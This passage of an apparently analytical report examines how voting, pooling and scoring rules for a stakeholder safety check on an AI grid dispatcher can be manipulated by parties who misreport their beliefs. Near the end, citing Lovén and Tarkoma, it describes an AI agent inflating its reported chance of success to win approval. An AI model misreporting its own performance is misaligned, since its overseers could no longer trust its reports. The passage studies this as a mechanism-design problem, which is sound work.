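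The median passes the test. When there are more than two outcomes, the geometric median also passes. It is the distribution with the smallest total distance to the reported ones, and is unrelated to the geometric pool. For an odd number of parties, at least three, the paper describes a game that produces it. Each party reports everyone's beliefs, not only its own. If all the reports match, the planner pools the beliefs they contain. If one party dissents, the planner follows its report only when the result is no better for the dissenter, judged by the beliefs that the others attribute to it. If the disagreement is wider, the outcome depends on who names the largest number. The game works as a proof, but a regulator seems unlikely to use it, and it requires the parties to know one another's beliefs precisely.

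### Medians with fixed extra votes

In 1980, Hervé Moulin identified every rule for pooling reports of a single number that treats the parties equally and lets nobody gain by misreporting. *Level-Strategypoof Belief Aggregation and Application to Majority Judgment under Uncertainty* (Laraki and Varloot, 2021) restates his result for probabilities. The result assumes that each party has a favourite value for the pool and likes other values less the further they are from it in either direction. Each rule takes the median of the n reports and some fixed extra votes, which Moulin called phantom voters. If the rule must also return the shared value when all the reports agree, its designer can freely choose n − 1 of these votes.

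A regulator that wants such a rule therefore only has to decide where to put the extra votes. With five parties there are four.

| Position of the four extra votes | Pooled figure | What it means for the check |
|---|---|---|
| All at 1 | The highest report | Every-model consensus |
| Two at 0, two at 1 | The median report | Three of five models must be within the limit |
| All at 0 | The lowest report | One model within the limit is enough |
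| 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 | The highest report, if all are below 0.2 | The verdict that exaggeration produces under a linear pool |
| All at some past accident rate | That rate, unless all reports lie on the same side of it | If the rate is within the limit, all five must report a higher risk than the limit to block |

The fourth row is the formula from the investment game. If a regulator announced this median as its rule, the parties would report honestly, and the pooled figure would be the same as the one a linear pool gives when they exaggerate. In the last row, the extra votes set the burden of proof. If the past rate is above the limit instead, the policy passes only if all five parties report a risk within the limit.

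Rules that treat the parties differently can also be strategy-proof. Moulin's general formula assigns a number to every possible coalition instead of placing n − 1 votes. For example, the pooled figure can be the higher of the hospital's report and the median of all five reports. The hospital could then raise the pooled figure alone, while any other party would need support. This rule would suit a group in which one party bears most of the harm, but it also lets the hospital block anything it likes.

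There is also some evidence that the median is accurate. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* proves that the median becomes more likely to be exactly right as the group grows, if members judge independently and each member's chance of guessing too low and chance of guessing too high are both below one half. This result may not carry over to a safety check, where the stakeholders are few, share much of their evidence and may lean in a known direction. For biased groups, the paper cites recent work by Kilinc that replaces the median with a higher or lower rank, chosen to offset the bias. Moving the extra votes has the same effect, but the regulator has to know the size of the bias.

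### Ordered scales of harm

Laraki and Varloot extend Moulin's medians from one number to a whole distribution when the outcomes have a natural order. They consider cases where nobody can pay experts for accurate forecasts because the event is far in the future or would be catastrophic, such as a volcanic eruption. They call a rule level-strategyproof if no expert can, by misreporting, move the pooled probability of crossing any threshold closer to the probability they believe. The rules that achieve this and treat experts equally take the median, again with extra votes, of the experts' probabilities that the outcome is at most a given level. They do this for every level, instead of pooling the probability of each outcome.

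The invented figures below give the probability that the hospital's longest outage in a year exceeds each length. This probability is one minus the cumulative probability and gives the same medians.

| Report | Over 1 hour | Over 4 hours | Over 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid operator | 4% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Wind-farm owner | 2% | 1.5% | 0.1% |
| Hospital | 6% | 3% | 0.2% |
| Median | 4% | 1.5% | 0.2% |

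The medians form a proper distribution, with 96% for an hour or less, 2.5% for one to four hours, 1.3% for four to 24 hours and 0.2% for anything longer. They always do, because every party's figures fall from left to right, so the medians can't rise. Taking the median of each bracket separately would have given 96%, 3%, 1.4% and 0.2%, which add up to 100.6%.

The hospital thinks the pooled estimate of 1.5% for outages of over four hours is too low. If it reports 50%, the median stays at 1.5%. If it reports anything less than 1.5%, the median falls further from the hospital's own estimate. The same is true of the other parties at every threshold, and none of them needs to know which threshold the regulator will use.

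This protection covers only thresholds. If the specification limited outages of between four and 24 hours, the hospital could manipulate the result. It puts the probability of such an outage at 2.8%, while the pooled probability is 1.3%. By reporting zero for outages of over 24 hours, the hospital lowers the pooled median for those outages to 0.1% and raises the pooled probability of the four-to-24-hour bracket to 1.4%. Laraki and Varloot prove that if the pooled probability of every event must depend only on the reports about that event, dictatorship is again the only level-strategyproof rule. They also show that with four or more outcomes, no non-dictatorial rule that respects unanimous certainty is strategyproof both for parties who care about thresholds and for parties who compare the distributions outcome by outcome. A regulator that wants to use these medians should therefore limit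 the probability of exceeding some level of harm.

A regulator may also want the pool to keep an event certain when every party considers it certain, and to keep a range of outcomes possible when every party considers it possible. The only level-strategyproof rules that do both and treat the parties equally pick the same rank among the parties' probabilities at every threshold, such as always the median or always the highest probability of exceeding it. Laraki and Varloot describe the highest-probability rule, which always follows the most worried expert, as the most cautious. In the example it gives 6%, 3% and 0.5%, and it amounts to every-model consensus applied to the whole scale.

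Using the median report for short outages and the most worried party's report for catastrophic ones can make a longer outage appear more likely than a shorter one, which is impossible. Suppose two parties report a 1% chance of an outage over four hours and 0.1% for one over 24 hours, while a third reports 5% for both. The pooled probabilities would be 1% for over four hours and 5% for over 24, even though every outage over 24 hours is also over four. Using the most worried party's report for short outages and the median for catastrophic ones is consistent, but a safety regulator would hardly want more caution about short outages.

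### Parties who want a particular verdict

These medians protect against parties who want the pool to be near their own belief. The gas-plant owner's belief is 0.5%, but he wants the pool to be at 100%. Moulin's theorem still applies to him in a sense, because he has a favourite value for the pool and can do no better than report it. Such a rule can therefore be strategy-proof about what parties want without revealing anything about what they believe. Dietrich and List's definition doesn't count his report as manipulation, because it moves the pool away from his belief.

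The median limits the damage a false report can do. In the outage table, suppose the limit is 2% for outages of over four hours. The honest median is 1.5%, so the policy passes. If the grid operator wants to stop the policy and reports 100% instead of 1%, the median rises to 3%, the hospital's figure, and the policy fails. Under a linear pool, the same report would have raised the figure to nearly 35%. If the hospital had believed 1.8%, the policy would still have passed under the median rule despite the operator's lie. With an odd number of parties, one misreporting party can move the median only between the two middle reports of the others. Two allies in a group of five can put it anywhere between the lowest and highest of the three remaining reports, and three allies can put it anywhere they like. The median therefore protects best against strategic misreporting when the honest parties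 roughly agree and outnumber those who want a particular verdict.

Dietrich and List are somewhat reassured that an opportunity to manipulate doesn't always lead to manipulation. A party has to know roughly what the others will report, work out which false report would help, and be willing to submit it. The first two conditions are easier to meet in a safety check than in most committees. The parties have probably argued over one another's models for months, and anyone with access to the verifier can try false models until one gives the desired verdict. Whether a party would be willing to lie is harder to settle by proof, which is partly why experimenters have tested average and median rules on people.

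## What is proved about vetoes and about rules that take in values

Parties report their beliefs under a pooling rule, but under a per-party rule each party gives only a yes or a no, which depends on both what it believes and what it wants. If the hospital refuses to sign, it may think a long outage is likely, or it may be unwilling to accept even a small chance of one. The other parties can't tell which.

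With a single policy and a fixed quota of signatures, honest voting is always best. Suppose the policy needs three signatures out of five. The hospital's vote matters only if exactly two of the other parties sign. In that case it decides between the policy and the present control room, so it should vote for whichever it prefers. The same reasoning works for any quota, including unanimity. The rule is therefore strategy-proof as a vote, although it does not reveal anyone's beliefs.

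### What brings bluffing back

This result depends on having only two outcomes. Suppose the developer has a lean version of the dispatcher with little backup and a reserve version that always keeps a gas plant running. The hospital and the wind-farm owner must both sign. The developer proposes the lean version first. If either party refuses, the developer proposes the reserve version. If either refuses that, the present control room stays. The invented figures below show how much each party values each outcome.

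| Party | Lean version | Reserve version | Present control room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 6 | 10 | 0 |
| Wind-farm owner | 10 | 4 | 0 |

The developer can determine which version is adopted by choosing the order of the proposals. If the lean version were the only proposal, the hospital and the owner would both sign it. If the reserve version comes next, the hospital refuses the lean one because it expects the owner to sign the reserve version rather than end up with nothing. If the developer proposes the reserve version first, the owner refuses it and gets the lean one.

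The hospital may not know the owner's values. If it thinks there is a 75% chance that he will sign the reserve version, refusing is worth 7.5 to it on average and signing is worth 6, so it refuses. If he won't sign, the region keeps the old control room even though both parties preferred the lean version. The owner can foresee this, so he has a reason to insist that he would never accept the reserve version, whether or not that is true.

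So far the hospital has not lied about any fact. That changes if the regulator accepts a refusal only when the refusing party submits a model with a probability of harm above the 1% limit. Suppose the hospital believes the risk is 0.4% with the lean version and 0.2% with the reserve version. It can triple both figures, which blocks the lean version at 1.2% and still lets the reserve version through at 0.6%. The ratio between the two figures still matches what the hospital believes, which makes the model harder to attack.

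Side payments also reward misreporting. Suppose the hospital believes another policy would raise the chance of a long outage by 0.5 percentage points, and a long outage would cost it £100 million. It should sign for any payment over £500,000. But if the policy is worth £3 million to the wind-farm owner, the hospital can report an increase of 2.5 percentage points instead and ask for £2.5 million. If three parties with the same true cost all do this, they ask for a total of £7.5 million, and the deal fails even though the £3 million gain is twice their combined true cost.

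### Rules that ask for both beliefs and values

Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that if at least three alternatives can win and nobody can ever gain by misreporting a ranking, the rule must be a dictatorship. Their theorem bears on whether a rule could ask the parties for their beliefs and values and choose among several policies without rewarding lies. It assumes that parties may rank the alternatives in any order. Rankings that come from probabilities and values are more regular, which leaves slightly more room for such a rule.

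Bahel and Sprumont (2020), in *Strategyproof Choice of Social Acts*, worked out exactly which rules for choosing a group's plan are both strategy-proof and unanimous. A plan names one outcome for every possible state of the world. Each party has a probability for each state and a value for each outcome, and it ranks plans by expected value. A rule is strategy-proof if no party ever gains by misreporting its probabilities or its values. It is unanimous if it chooses the plan that all parties like best whenever they share a favourite. The model assumes that there are at least two parties, two states and three outcomes, that any combination of outcomes across states is a possible plan, and that no party is ever indifferent between two plans.

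Under every rule that meets these conditions, each state is under the control of one party, and the outcome in that state is that party's favourite. The designer divides the states into blocks in advance and assigns control within each block in one of three ways:

- **Constant:** the designer fixes which party controls which states.
- **Bilaterally dictatorial:** the designer names two parties and a menu of events, meaning sets of states. One party gets the event on the menu that it considers most likely, and the other gets the rest of the block. The events must together cover the block, none may contain another, and no state may belong to all of them.
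- **Bilaterally consensual:** the designer gives each of two parties one part of the block, and they swap if each considers the other's part more likely.

Conversely, every rule built in this way is strategy-proof and unanimous. For the grid, the outcomes could be the lean version, the reserve version and the present control room, and the states could be a cold winter and a mild one. A bilaterally dictatorial rule could let the hospital choose the dispatcher for whichever winter it considers more likely, and let the wind-farm owner choose for the other. The hospital has no reason to lie about which winter it considers more likely, because it would rather control that one. But the regulator learns only which winter the hospital picked, so a hospital that puts the chance of a cold winter at 55% gives the same answer as one that puts it at 95%. The other parties have no influence, since at most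 two parties can affect the outcome in any one state.

These rules also exclude compromise. In the paper's example, two city councillors choose a site for an airport. Each values their own favourite site at 1 and the other's favourite at 0, and both value a third site at 0.99. No strategy-proof and unanimous rule can select the third site in any state. For given beliefs, a strategy-proof rule can respond only to each party's ranking of the outcomes, not to how much more the party values one outcome than another. A rule that chose the third site here would also have to choose it if both councillors valued it at 0.01, and then one of them could gain by misreporting. Bahel and Sprumont also prove that only a dictatorship remains if the chosen plan must be efficient, meaning that no other plan is better for some party and worse for none, judged by the parties' own beliefs.

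With only two outcomes, there is no compromise to exclude and the theorem does not hold. A rule that adopts a single policy when three of five parties sign off is strategy-proof and unanimous, and all five parties can influence the result. The restriction to two parties per state applies only once the developer adds a second version of the dispatcher.

#### How far the theorem applies to a safety check

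The theorem assumes that plans can combine any outcomes across states. Bahel and Sprumont note that this excludes insurance, because a couple can't collect after a fire without also paying the premium in years without one. Approving an AI dispatcher is often more like buying insurance than choosing an airport site, because a regulator can't accept its savings in ordinary weather without also accepting its risks in storms. *Manipulation of Belief Aggregation Rules* raises the same objection for its investment problem, where more wealth in one state means less in another.

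A regulator could avoid this objection by treating the choice of dispatcher as the outcome, since it can license different dispatchers for different winters. But the main model assumes that a party values an outcome equally in every state, and the hospital would value the reserve version far more in a cold winter. The theorem is therefore better evidence about licences that vary with conditions than about approval of a single policy with uncertain effects.

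Even less is possible if different states offer different options, because beliefs can then affect control only among states with identical options. Otherwise, a party could misreport which state is likelier to gain control of the one that offers its favourite option. If no two states offer the same options, the rule cannot depend on beliefs.

#### When honesty has to be obvious

A party might lie under a strategy-proof rule because it doesn't see that honesty is best. Economists call a rule obviously strategy-proof if, at the point where a party could first lie, the worst result of staying honest is at least as good as the best result of lying. *Obviously Strategy-proof Choice of Social Acts* (Panda and Pramanik, 2026) proves that in Bahel and Sprumont's main model, only dictatorships are both unanimous and obviously strategy-proof.

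To see why, suppose the hospital always controls some states and the wind-farm owner always controls others. The hospital likes the reserve version best and the lean version almost as much, and it detests the present control room. If it answers honestly, the owner might choose the control room for his states. If it pretends to like the lean version best, the owner might choose the reserve version for his. The hospital prefers the second result, so honesty isn't obviously best. In Panda and Pramanik's proof, whichever of the two parties first has to answer differently in the two cases faces a similar comparison. The hospital's answer doesn't influence the owner's choice, so the comparison is misleading, but a party that distrusts the process might well make it.

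Sign-off on a single policy passes this test if all parties must sign. Refusing always keeps the present control room, and signing leads either to that or to the policy, so a supporter risks nothing by signing and an opponent risks nothing by refusing. A rule that needs only three of five signatures fails the test, because a supporter might sign and see the policy rejected, or refuse and see it adopted anyway.

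### Why beliefs and values don't separate cleanly

A regulator might instead keep facts and values apart, as the mixture rule does, but this has a problem even if everyone is honest. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs*, considered procedures in which the group's beliefs depend only on the parties' beliefs and its values only on their values. They proved that such a procedure can adopt every belief all parties share, and never choose one option when every party prefers another, only if its procedure for beliefs is dictatorial.

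The invented example below shows how the conditions conflict. In a cold winter, a new policy protects the hospital by limiting the wind farm's exports, and in a mild winter it does the reverse.

| Party | Cold winter | Mild winter | Believed chance of a cold winter | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | +£1 million | −£1.5 million | 90% | +£0.75 million |
| Wind-farm owner | −£1.5 million | +£1 million | 10% | +£0.75 million |
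| Both together | −£0.5 million | −£0.5 million | | |

Both parties want the policy, but a regulator that gives their money equal weight will reject it whatever the pooled probability, because together they lose £500,000 in either winter. The regulator could avoid overruling this unanimous preference by adopting one party's beliefs and values wholesale, but then that party would be a dictator.

The conflict can also arise when a group doesn't have to aggregate beliefs and values separately. Philippe Mongin proved a related result for such groups in 1995. *Manipulation of Belief Aggregation Rules* summarises it as showing that, when people disagree on both beliefs and tastes, only a dictatorship can respect unanimous preferences between uncertain prospects and also maximise expected utility.

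One way out is to give unanimous preferences less authority. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler showed in 2004 that a group can average beliefs and values separately if it has to follow unanimous preferences only where the parties agree on the relevant probabilities. In the example, the regulator could then reject the policy without violating this weaker condition. *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (Dietrich 2021) also requires the group to update correctly on new evidence. Together with continuity and a minimal form of respect for unanimity, this requirement leaves only rules that average values and pool beliefs geometrically. But these results assume honest reports, and geometric pooling is the rule that lets a single party force a dangerous policy through with a report close enough to zero.

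### Agreement for incompatible reasons

The hospital and the wind-farm owner agree on the policy only because they disagree about the facts, which economists and philosophers call spurious unanimity. The hospital wants the policy only if the probability of a cold winter is above 60%, and the owner wants it only if that probability is below 40%. If they settled on a shared probability, at least one of them would withdraw its support.

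Per-party sign-off can't detect this because it records only signatures, not reasons. The consequences can be worse when each party knows something the other doesn't. Suppose a long outage at the hospital requires both a line failure and an emergency generator failure, the two are independent, and the harm limit is 0.5%. The grid operator estimates a 10% chance of line failure and a 1% chance of generator failure. The gas-plant owner estimates 1% for the line and 10% for the generators. Both calculate a 0.1% risk of a long outage and sign. If each is right about the component it considers weaker, the true risk is 1%, twice the limit.

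Pooling the totals doesn't help, since the average of 0.1% and 0.1% is 0.1%. Every-model consensus also approves the policy. The regulator can discover the problem only by comparing the models part by part, but this requires the parties to make factual claims, and the main attraction of sign-off is that they don't have to. If the regulator can overturn signatures because of the models behind them, the parties have a reason to shape those models. Collecting the models after the vote doesn't change this if the regulator can still reverse the result.

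The reply that informed parties are entitled to take risks for their own reasons is persuasive when two investors bet against each other with their own money, but less so when a hospital takes risks that fall on patients who have not agreed to them.

### Limits on blocking

In 1981, Moulin proposed the proportional veto core, a compromise between unanimous and majority sign-off in which a group's power to block grows with its size. A group of s out of n parties can block an option if all its members prefer more than a fraction 1 − s/n of the menu to that option. The core consists of the options that no group can block.

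*Where Should Society Draw the Line* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) adapts this idea to the question of which options a society should permit. The paper comes from Brill's ARIA project on safety preferences, and one of its examples is which dispatch actions an autonomous energy grid may take without human approval. In this version, each party also reports which options it finds acceptable, and no party can help block an option it accepts.

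Dong and colleagues also describe the veto as a game with budgets. Suppose there are five parties and 12 candidate policies, and removing a policy takes one token. Each party gets slightly less than 12/5 = 2.4 tokens, so one party can remove two policies, two allies can remove four by combining their tokens, and three can remove seven. All five together have slightly too few tokens to remove all 12. Dong and colleagues prove that their core excludes a policy exactly when every way of spending the budgets that doesn't remove the policy is open to challenge. A group can challenge if all its members reject the policy and it can spend its own tokens differently to improve the worst outcome for each member, however the others respond.

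Protecting minorities in this way doesn't guarantee that a permitted option has much support. In data from nine political surveys, only 4% of voters typically approved of the least popular option that the consent core permitted. Doubling every budget would ensure majority support, but it would also double the power of a lone objector. Dong and colleagues prefer an approval-weighted version, in which a group's blocking power against an option is its size divided by the number of parties who accept that option. The table applies their formulas to the 12 policies, assuming that the objectors reject all 12 and rank them identically, and that everyone else accepts all 12.

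| Rule | Policies one objector can block | Two objectors | Three objectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent core | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| Consent core with doubled budgets | 4 | 9 | 12 |
| Approval-weighted core | 2 | 7 | 12 |

These limits hold even if the objectors are lying. If the gas-plant owner declares all 12 policies unacceptable, it still removes only two. For each excluded policy, the regulator can also identify a group whose objections were enough to block it, so the regulator knows whose claims to examine.

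A party can still bluff within the limits. The ban on blocking acceptable options doesn't prevent the hospital's behaviour in the two-version example, where it refused a policy it found acceptable, because the hospital decides what to report as acceptable and can say that the lean version isn't. If it expects others to remove the policy it fears most, it can also use its own veto on the strongest rival to its favourite. Dong and colleagues assume that voters are truthful and leave incentives to future work.

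The protection a proportional veto gives also depends on which options are on the menu. If the only options are one policy and the present control room, the consent core blocks the policy only when more than half the parties object, so a minority has no protection. The developer can also weaken a veto by submitting three nearly identical versions of a risky policy, because a lone objector can block only two of them. A fault that all 12 policies share is more dangerous still. If only the water company has discovered that every policy relies on the same broken weather feed, it can block two of them, and the other ten remain.

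### Searching for a mixture that everyone accepts

Sometimes no single policy is acceptable to everyone but a random mixture is. A developer could send 90% of traffic to a powerful but risky model and 10% to a robust fallback. Choo, Goldberg and Teh (2026), in *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries*, designed algorithms that search for such mixtures. Each stakeholder assigns a value to every option and accepts a mixture only if its expected value meets a minimum. The algorithms are not given these values or minimums. They propose mixtures for the stakeholders to accept or reject until they find one that everyone accepts or prove that none exists.

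In one example, three stakeholders each reject at least one of three options, leaving none that everyone accepts. However, everyone accepts a mixture of the options in shares of 25%, 60% and 15%. The third stakeholder values the options at 0.2, 0.2 and 1 and requires a value of at least 0.3, so the third option's share must be at least 12.5%.

Choo and colleagues set strategic reporting aside, but in their example a stakeholder can gain by misreporting. Their deterministic algorithm gives the first option as large a share as it can, so if everyone is honest, the third stakeholder gets exactly 12.5% of its favourite. If the third stakeholder rejects every mixture with less than 20% of its favourite, and the other two stay honest, the algorithm returns a mixture of 25%, 55% and 20%. The third stakeholder's expected value rises from 0.3 to 0.36. If the third stakeholder demands 25%, the algorithm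 reports that no acceptable mixture exists, because the other two can't accept more than about 23%.

Choo and colleagues recommend changing the menu in that case, for example by adding mitigations, rather than searching longer for a compromise. This is good advice when stakeholders are honest, but if they are strategic, an acceptable mixture may already exist, and the developer could spend months redesigning a system because someone asked for more than they needed.

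### Unanimity and candour

The results so far treat the parties' information as fixed, but parties usually talk before they sign. In *Deliberation, Preference Uncertainty, and Voting Rules* (2006), a theoretical paper, David Austen-Smith and Timothy Feddersen studied committees whose members share private information and then vote. They found that requiring unanimity makes it harder for members to be candid, even though it might seem to encourage careful discussion.

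Suppose the wind-farm owner, the hospital and the grid operator have each run one private test of the dispatcher. The owner would approve it with at most one bad result among the three, but he doesn't know whether the other two are as lenient or would refuse after a single bad result. His own test went badly. If all three must sign, he loses nothing by reporting a good result, because he can still veto the dispatcher after hearing the other reports. If both of the others report good results, his lie may persuade a stricter colleague to approve the policy the owner wants. If either reports a bad one, he knows there were at least two bad results, and he refuses to sign.

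If two signatures are enough, the same lie can backfire. Suppose the hospital also reports a bad result, and both of the others turn out to be lenient. They believe there is only one bad result, so they sign, and the policy passes over the objection of the owner, who knows there were two. This risk gives him a reason to be honest, but what he hopes to gain by lying may outweigh it.

Austen-Smith and Feddersen's general result is that a unanimity rule allows fully candid discussion only if everyone knows that all members have identical preferences over the alternatives. Stakeholders in a safety check will rarely meet that condition. Majority rule can sometimes allow full candour even when members are unsure of one another's preferences.

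Per-party sign-off can therefore make a party's vote honest but its earlier statements less honest. A regulator that requires every signature may collect honest votes from parties who have misled one another about the evidence. The model assumes, however, that false statements carry no penalty and that nobody can verify what the parties say. If the regulator can inspect the wind-farm owner's test records, the owner can't hide the bad result as easily.

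## Paying for honest reports when the reporter has a stake

A regulator can't inspect a party's beliefs the way it can inspect test records, but it can wait to see what happens and pay each party according to how good its forecast was. This works for forecasters who care only about the payment, but in a safety check, a party may care far more about the verdict.

### Scores that reward honesty

A proper scoring rule is a payment that depends on the forecast and the outcome, and an honest forecast earns the most on average. Let h be the reported probability of harm, and let y be 1 if the harm happens and 0 if it doesn't. The quadratic score pays

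a − b(y − h)²

and the logarithmic score pays

a + b ln h if the harm happens, or a + b ln(1 − h) if it doesn't.

The number b sets how strongly the payment depends on accuracy, and a is a fixed sum. The general formulas in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) allow a to differ between outcomes, so a regulator can present the same incentives as fines or as rewards.

A party that believes p and reports h loses b(h − p)² on average under the quadratic score. Under the logarithmic score it loses b[p ln(p/h) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − h))]. Both losses are zero only when h equals p.

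If the report also influences a decision that the party cares about, the party is rewarded both for accuracy and for what the report triggers, as Lovén and Tarkoma (2026) describe in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*. The penalty for a small lie is very small because it is quadratic, so halving the lie cuts the penalty to a quarter. But the party gains its full stake, S, as soon as the report crosses the harm limit. It therefore profits from any lie that crosses the limit and is smaller than √(S/b). However large b is, a party whose belief is close enough to the limit will gain by lying.

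### The price of deterring one blocking lie

In the five-party example, the gas-plant owner believes the probability of harm is 0.0001 and has to report about 0.0046 to push the linear pool over the limit. Suppose that blocking the policy is worth £1 million to him and, for now, that the regulator can score his report even if the policy never runs. The figures that follow are this report's own calculations.

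Under the quadratic score, the lie costs him b × 0.0045², or about 0.00002b, so b has to exceed about £49 billion for the lie to cost him more than £1 million. Under the logarithmic score, the lie costs him about 0.0041b, so b has to exceed about £240 million.

The sums are this large because the harm is rare. The quadratic score depends on the difference between two probabilities, and when both are close to zero, even a 46-fold exaggeration produces only a small difference. The logarithmic score depends on their ratio, which reduces the sum needed, but it still weights the result by how often the harm happens. If every probability in the example were 100 times larger, b would need to be only £4.9 million for the quadratic score and £1.8 million for the logarithmic one.

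The £49 billion overstates how much money would change hands, because most of the quadratic score's range covers reports that nobody would make. But the payments are large under any proper score that deters the exaggeration. In a year without an outage, which is almost every year, reporting 0.0046 instead of 0.0001 has to cost a party about £1 million to cancel the gain. A party that honestly believes 0.0046 faces the same charge, and will report it only if it gets back about 216 times as much in the one year in 217 when an outage happens. So after an outage, any such score must leave a party that reported 0.0046 at least £221 million better off than if it had reported 0.0001. With the scales above, the difference is about £440 million under the quadratic score and £930 million under the logarithmic one.

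That promise is dangerous to make to the owner of a backup power plant. If his attempt to block the policy fails, he would gain hundreds of millions of pounds when the hospital loses power, and he could help cause the outage by keeping his plant from starting. Scoring theory normally rules this out by assumption. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) quotes John McCarthy's 1956 condition that neither the forecaster nor the person asking can influence the event.

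Fines this large cause other problems. Under the logarithmic score with no fixed sum added, even an honest owner owes about £2.2 billion after an outage. If he can lose at most £100 million before going bankrupt, he does better to report zero than 0.0001, because that saves him about £24,000 in a normal year and costs him nothing extra in a year with an outage. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) also points out that a score that is proper for someone who cares only about average earnings need not be proper for someone who dislikes risk. A cautious owner with no interest in the verdict might overstate the risk to reduce the fine he would owe after an outage.

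The pooling rule affects the price even more than the scoring rule does. The table gives the smallest b that deters the same owner, who believes the probability is 0.0001 and gains £1 million from blocking.

| Rule | Report needed to block | Quadratic score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus, every-model | 0.001 | £1.2 trillion | £1.5 billion |
| Linear pool | 0.0046 | £49 billion | £240 million |
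| Geometric pool | 0.91 | £1.2 million | £0.4 million |

The geometric pool is vulnerable to forcing, but the owner has to tell such a large lie that an ordinary score can punish it. For example, a wind-farm owner who believes the probability is 0.01 reports one in ten million. Deterring that lie for a stake of £1 million takes a b of £10 billion with the quadratic score but only about £9.5 million with the logarithmic score, which heavily penalises anyone who called an event nearly impossible shortly before it happened. A regulator that wants to use the geometric pool should therefore pair it with the logarithmic score.

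### Cancelling the stake

Instead of outweighing the stake, a regulator that knows its size can subtract it. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, gives the example of a mayor who will hold a ceremony in the park or in a banquet hall, depending on the chance of rain. The weather forecaster is related to the owner of the hall and gains if the mayor hires it. The mayor can pay the forecaster a proper score minus whatever the decision is worth to her. If the forecaster reports h and the outcome is x, the payment is

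C(h, x) = G(h) − G\*(h)·h + G\*ₓ(h) − v(x, d(h)).

Here h is the full list of reported probabilities, d(h) is the decision that the report leads to, and v is what that decision is worth to the forecaster if x happens. G can be any convex function, and G\* is its gradient (or a substitute where G has a kink). The first three terms are the general form of a proper score. Subtracting v from the payment cancels what the forecaster gains from the decision, so only the score influences her report. Boutilier proves that every proper payment to a forecaster with a stake has this form.

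The regulator therefore charges the gas-plant owner £1 million whenever it rejects the policy, on top of a score that can be as small as the regulator likes. This is far cheaper than a £49 billion score. The regulator doesn't have to reveal in advance how it will decide, as long as it promises to make the right deduction for whatever it does. But it has to know v for every combination of decision and outcome.

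A payment scheme also has to get the parties to take part. If the regulator would reject the policy without a model from the gas-plant owner, the owner can get his £1 million by staying silent. To make participation worthwhile under any default decision, Boutilier requires that an honest party expect at least as much as its favourite decision would give it. In the simplest scheme that meets this condition, the regulator pays each party whatever it loses when the decision goes against it. Boutilier thinks this is worth doing when the expert's interest is small compared with the decision maker's, or roughly aligned with it. The regulator could instead compel parties to take part, which seems reasonable for a licensed power company. It would be harder to justify charging a hospital for a rejection it sought on safety grounds.

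Boutilier bounds the gain from misreporting when the regulator knows the stake only roughly. If the regulator knows every value of v to within an interval of width δ, a party can gain at most 2δ by misreporting, or δ if the regulator always uses the same point in each interval, such as the midpoint. With δ at £100,000 and the midpoint rule, the b that deters the owner's lie falls to a tenth of its earlier value, but that is still £4.9 billion for the quadratic score and £24 million for the logarithmic one. Boutilier also suggests a score that penalises lies most heavily near the point where the decision changes. This helps, but rare harms leave little room for error. With a quadratic score and a b of £100 million, a remaining incentive of £100,000 would still make shifts of up to 0.03 profitable, about 30 times the harm limit.

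Lovén and Tarkoma let an AI agent lie about its probability of success and move the approval threshold to compensate. In one of their examples, the person in charge wants to approve agents with at least a 40% chance of success, and approval is worth 0.09 to the agent in units of the quadratic score. An agent at exactly 40% would lose (0.7 − 0.4)² = 0.09 in expected score by reporting 70%, which equals the value of approval. If the threshold is 70%, only agents above 40% gain by reporting enough to be approved, so the right agents get approval even though many of them lied.

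This also requires knowing the stake, and for rare harms the bar may have to be far below the limit it enforces. If the wind-farm owner's report alone decided the verdict, his stake was £1 million and b was £240 million under the logarithmic score, the regulator would have to demand a report no higher than about six in a million to enforce a limit of one in a thousand. With the quadratic score, no bar would work unless b was at least £1 trillion. Everyone who believes a figure between the bar and the limit reports exactly the bar. Lovén and Tarkoma note that this does no harm if the report is used only for screening, but it would distort a pooled model.

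### When only the party knows its stake

The gas-plant owner's stake depends on his contracts and costs, which he knows much better than the regulator does. Cowgill (2026), in *Contracting for Decision-Relevant Beliefs*, proves that this knowledge gap rules out exact honesty if the regulator asks only for beliefs and uses them to make the decision. Suppose there are two possible stakes, however close together, and a party with either one could hold any belief. Then any payment scheme that makes honesty optimal for both must be paired with a decision that ignores the forecast.

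Suppose an owner's belief is right at the point where the verdict changes. If blocking is worth £1 million to him, he is honest on both sides of that point only if a blocking report costs him exactly £1 million. If blocking is worth £1.1 million, the report must cost exactly that. The regulator sees only the reported belief, so it can't match the cost to both stakes. This doesn't contradict Boutilier's bounds, because Cowgill's theorem is about perfect honesty, and a small uncertainty about the stake still leaves only a small gain from lying.

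Cowgill proposes asking reporters for their stake as well as their belief. In his example, a manager privately values a factory expansion at some amount between 0 and 1 and privately estimates the chance of high demand. The firm expands if the two numbers she reports add up to at least 1, and she pays 1 if expansion is followed by low demand. She then has no reason to lie about either number. The charge works like liability for harm. A wind-farm owner who would gain £1 million from approval but owe £1 billion after an outage wants approval only if he believes the risk of an outage is below 0.001.

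However, somebody with a stake of £5 million would accept a risk of 0.005. Under Cowgill's rules, the decision generally depends on the stake as well as the belief, which makes sense for a firm that shares in the manager's gains but not for a regulator protecting patients. A fixed harm limit that applies regardless of stake requires the minimum stake for approval to jump from the lowest possible value to the highest as the believed risk crosses the limit. Cowgill shows that no scheme can implement such a jump and keep reports honest, even if the party must report both stake and belief. The regulator could replace the jump with a steep slope, but a steeper slope requires larger extra payments to keep the party honest.

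Honest reports are easier to get when the reporter's stake is a bribe from a third party. Wüthrich, York and Parkes study cities and other decision makers that pay experts for predictions while third parties may try to bribe those experts. With a large enough budget, the decision maker can make bribery unprofitable. This might protect a regulator that hires consultants to write the world model, but it doesn't help with a party that profits from the verdict itself.

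### A successful block removes the evidence against it

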